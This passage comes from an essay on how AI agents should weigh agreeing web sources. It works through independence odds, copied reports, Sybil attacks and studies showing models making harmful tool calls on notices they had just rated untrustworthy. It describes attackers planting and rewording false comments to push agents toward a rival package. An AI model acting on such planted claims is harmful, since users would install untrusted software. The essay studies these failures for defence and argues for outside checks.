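The gap can be much wider when a model has tools. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had models rate the credibility of invented notices, then asked them to act on the notices. Depending on the model and the test, the models made harmful tool calls in 27% to 99% of the cases they had just rated untrustworthy. This resembles the failure in the package experiments, where a model correctly repeated that a claim was only the publisher's own statement but still relied on it.

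When Kanaan and colleagues did not ask models for a rating first, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. A test that includes this step will therefore make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a rating. A simple warning beforehand significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. However, measures that made models better at telling credible notices from false ones did not consistently make their actions safer, so a developer has to test the actions directly.

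### Three sources or one

Repetition ought to count for something when it comes from separate people. Suppose a commenter says that the timeout setting is broken, and the agent starts with even odds. Suppose too that commenters are right 80% of the time, whether the setting works or not. A comment saying it is broken is then four times as likely if that is true (80%) as if it is false (20%), so it multiplies the odds by four:

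final odds = starting odds × (0.8 ÷ 0.2)ⁿ, for n independent sources that agree

Three independent comments give odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%. If the second and third commenters copied the first, the agent has only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

An agent will rarely be sure which case it is in. The last column of the table shows the odds if there is a 10% chance that all the comments come from one person and a 90% chance that they are all independent.

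| Comments that agree | All independent | All copies of one | 10% chance that all are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 10 | About 1,000,000 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

A 10% doubt that three agreeing comments are independent cuts the odds that they are right from 64 to 1 to 20 to 1. With ten agreeing comments and the same doubt, the odds are lower than with three, because perfect agreement among that many suggests copying. Ten independent people who are each right 80% of the time would all be right only about 11% of the time, and would almost never all be wrong.

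Even 4 to 1 is too high if the comment comes from an attacker, because the 80% figure describes ordinary commenters. An attacker who wants to sell a replacement package will report that the setting is broken whether or not it is, so the report shouldn't change the odds at all. In a Sybil attack, the attacker uses many fake accounts to make this one uninformative report look like many independent ones.

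### Finding a shared origin

An agent can compare dates, as with circular citations, and check which source each page names and whether the accounts behind the comments appeared on the same day. It can also compare the wording, especially the mistakes. Independent writers often agree on true details because they are describing the same thing, but they are unlikely to invent the same false one. If two pages both call the coati a "Brazilian aardvark", they almost certainly trace back to the same source.

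A careful copyist can remove most of these clues. A language model can rewrite a claim in seconds, and websites rarely publish the registration details that would connect several accounts to one person. So finding no sign of copying is only weak evidence that sources are independent.

Models also have trouble using the information when they have it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested four models on news claims backed either by one report or by several versions of the same report. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

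| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| The same copies, with a table of each one's original source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
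| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

A model that counted sources correctly would accept about as many claims when told that several reports shared an origin as when given only one report. None of the four models did this consistently. Two extra copies of a report raised phi4's acceptance rate from 21% to 90%, and a note that the copies shared an origin lowered it only to 82%. Given the note, Gemini Pro rejected every claim, including true ones, as though the note were a warning that the story was false.

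Identical copies of a report had much less effect on Gemini Pro than on the two smaller models, but it accepted every claim once the reports used different words. Someone planting a claim can easily exploit this by rewording each copy.

Counting each source only once is a common remedy for double counting, and some of the newest models can apply this rule precisely. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) used artificial problems in which two sources each produced three reports. In one set, the reports from each source carried the same label but had independent errors. In all 744 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each came within 0.001 of the answer obtained by using only the first report from each source.

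The rule didn't suit those problems because it threw away good evidence. If each report were right 80% of the time and all six agreed, the correct odds would be 4,096 to 1, while counting one report per source gives 16 to 1. This error at least makes an agent too cautious rather than too confident. But an agent needs to know whether two reports could be wrong for the same reason, not just whether they have the same source. Ten programmers who each test the timeout setting on their own computers provide ten useful results, even if they all post them in one thread.

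AI-written pages make independence still harder to judge, because two unrelated websites may have used the same model. In simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), models answered questions from document collections that gradually filled with the models' own writing. On opinion questions, every model cited its own earlier texts disproportionately often, and the answers grew more alike. An agent in that position could find many sources that agree only because they repeat its own opinion.

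Asking several models doesn't get around this. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) had three models from different companies, chosen because their training was as independent as possible, vote on answers. Their mistakes were still correlated, because all three had read the same retrieved text. A false comment persuasive enough to mislead one model has a good chance of misleading the others.

### Whether better models could replace outside checks

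Newer and larger models resist some of these attacks better, as the largest Claude model did in the Context Hub test. Progress is uneven, though. The false claims about rival packages never worked on GPT-5.5 but often worked on Claude Opus 5, which is also a strong model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got the arithmetic exactly right, which suggests that the latest models can reason well about dependent sources when they are told clearly how the sources depend on each other. On a forum, nobody gives them that information.

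In many of the failures above, the model had the relevant information but didn't use it. For example, it had identified a table as a duplicate or had just rated a notice as untrustworthy. Better training should reduce such errors, as it did for Gemma, and could eventually make warning notes and instructions about repetition unnecessary.

Training cannot help a model use information it never receives. Suppose the library's maintainer and the publisher of the replacement package each post a comment with exactly the same words. If the page-reading tool drops the user names, the model receives identical input in both cases and has no basis for treating them differently.

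A capable agent could investigate further by reopening the page in a browser to find the name, reading the edit history, looking up the age of the package or testing the setting. This is probably the best argument for relying on better models, because an agent that investigates can replace many checks that a developer would otherwise have to build. But it can only look up what somebody has recorded. Because it depends on the website to keep an edit history and on the registry to publish dates, better models make good provenance records more useful.

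Scale is another reason to keep some checks outside the model. If agents encounter planted claims 100,000 times a day and a model rejects 99.9% of them, the claims still mislead agents 100 times a day. Attackers can also improve their odds. Millions of people may use the same model, so an attacker can test different wordings on it in private and post only one that works. Better wording doesn't weaken a rule that a person must approve any package from an unknown publisher before it is installed, although it might still persuade that person.

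Outside checks also get better as models do. The standing check and AuthorityFlow, for example, rely on a model's reading of the text. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google DeepMind paper, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) treat good judgement and outside checks as complementary. They argue that agents need to be competent judges of knowledge, supported by technical systems for tracking provenance.
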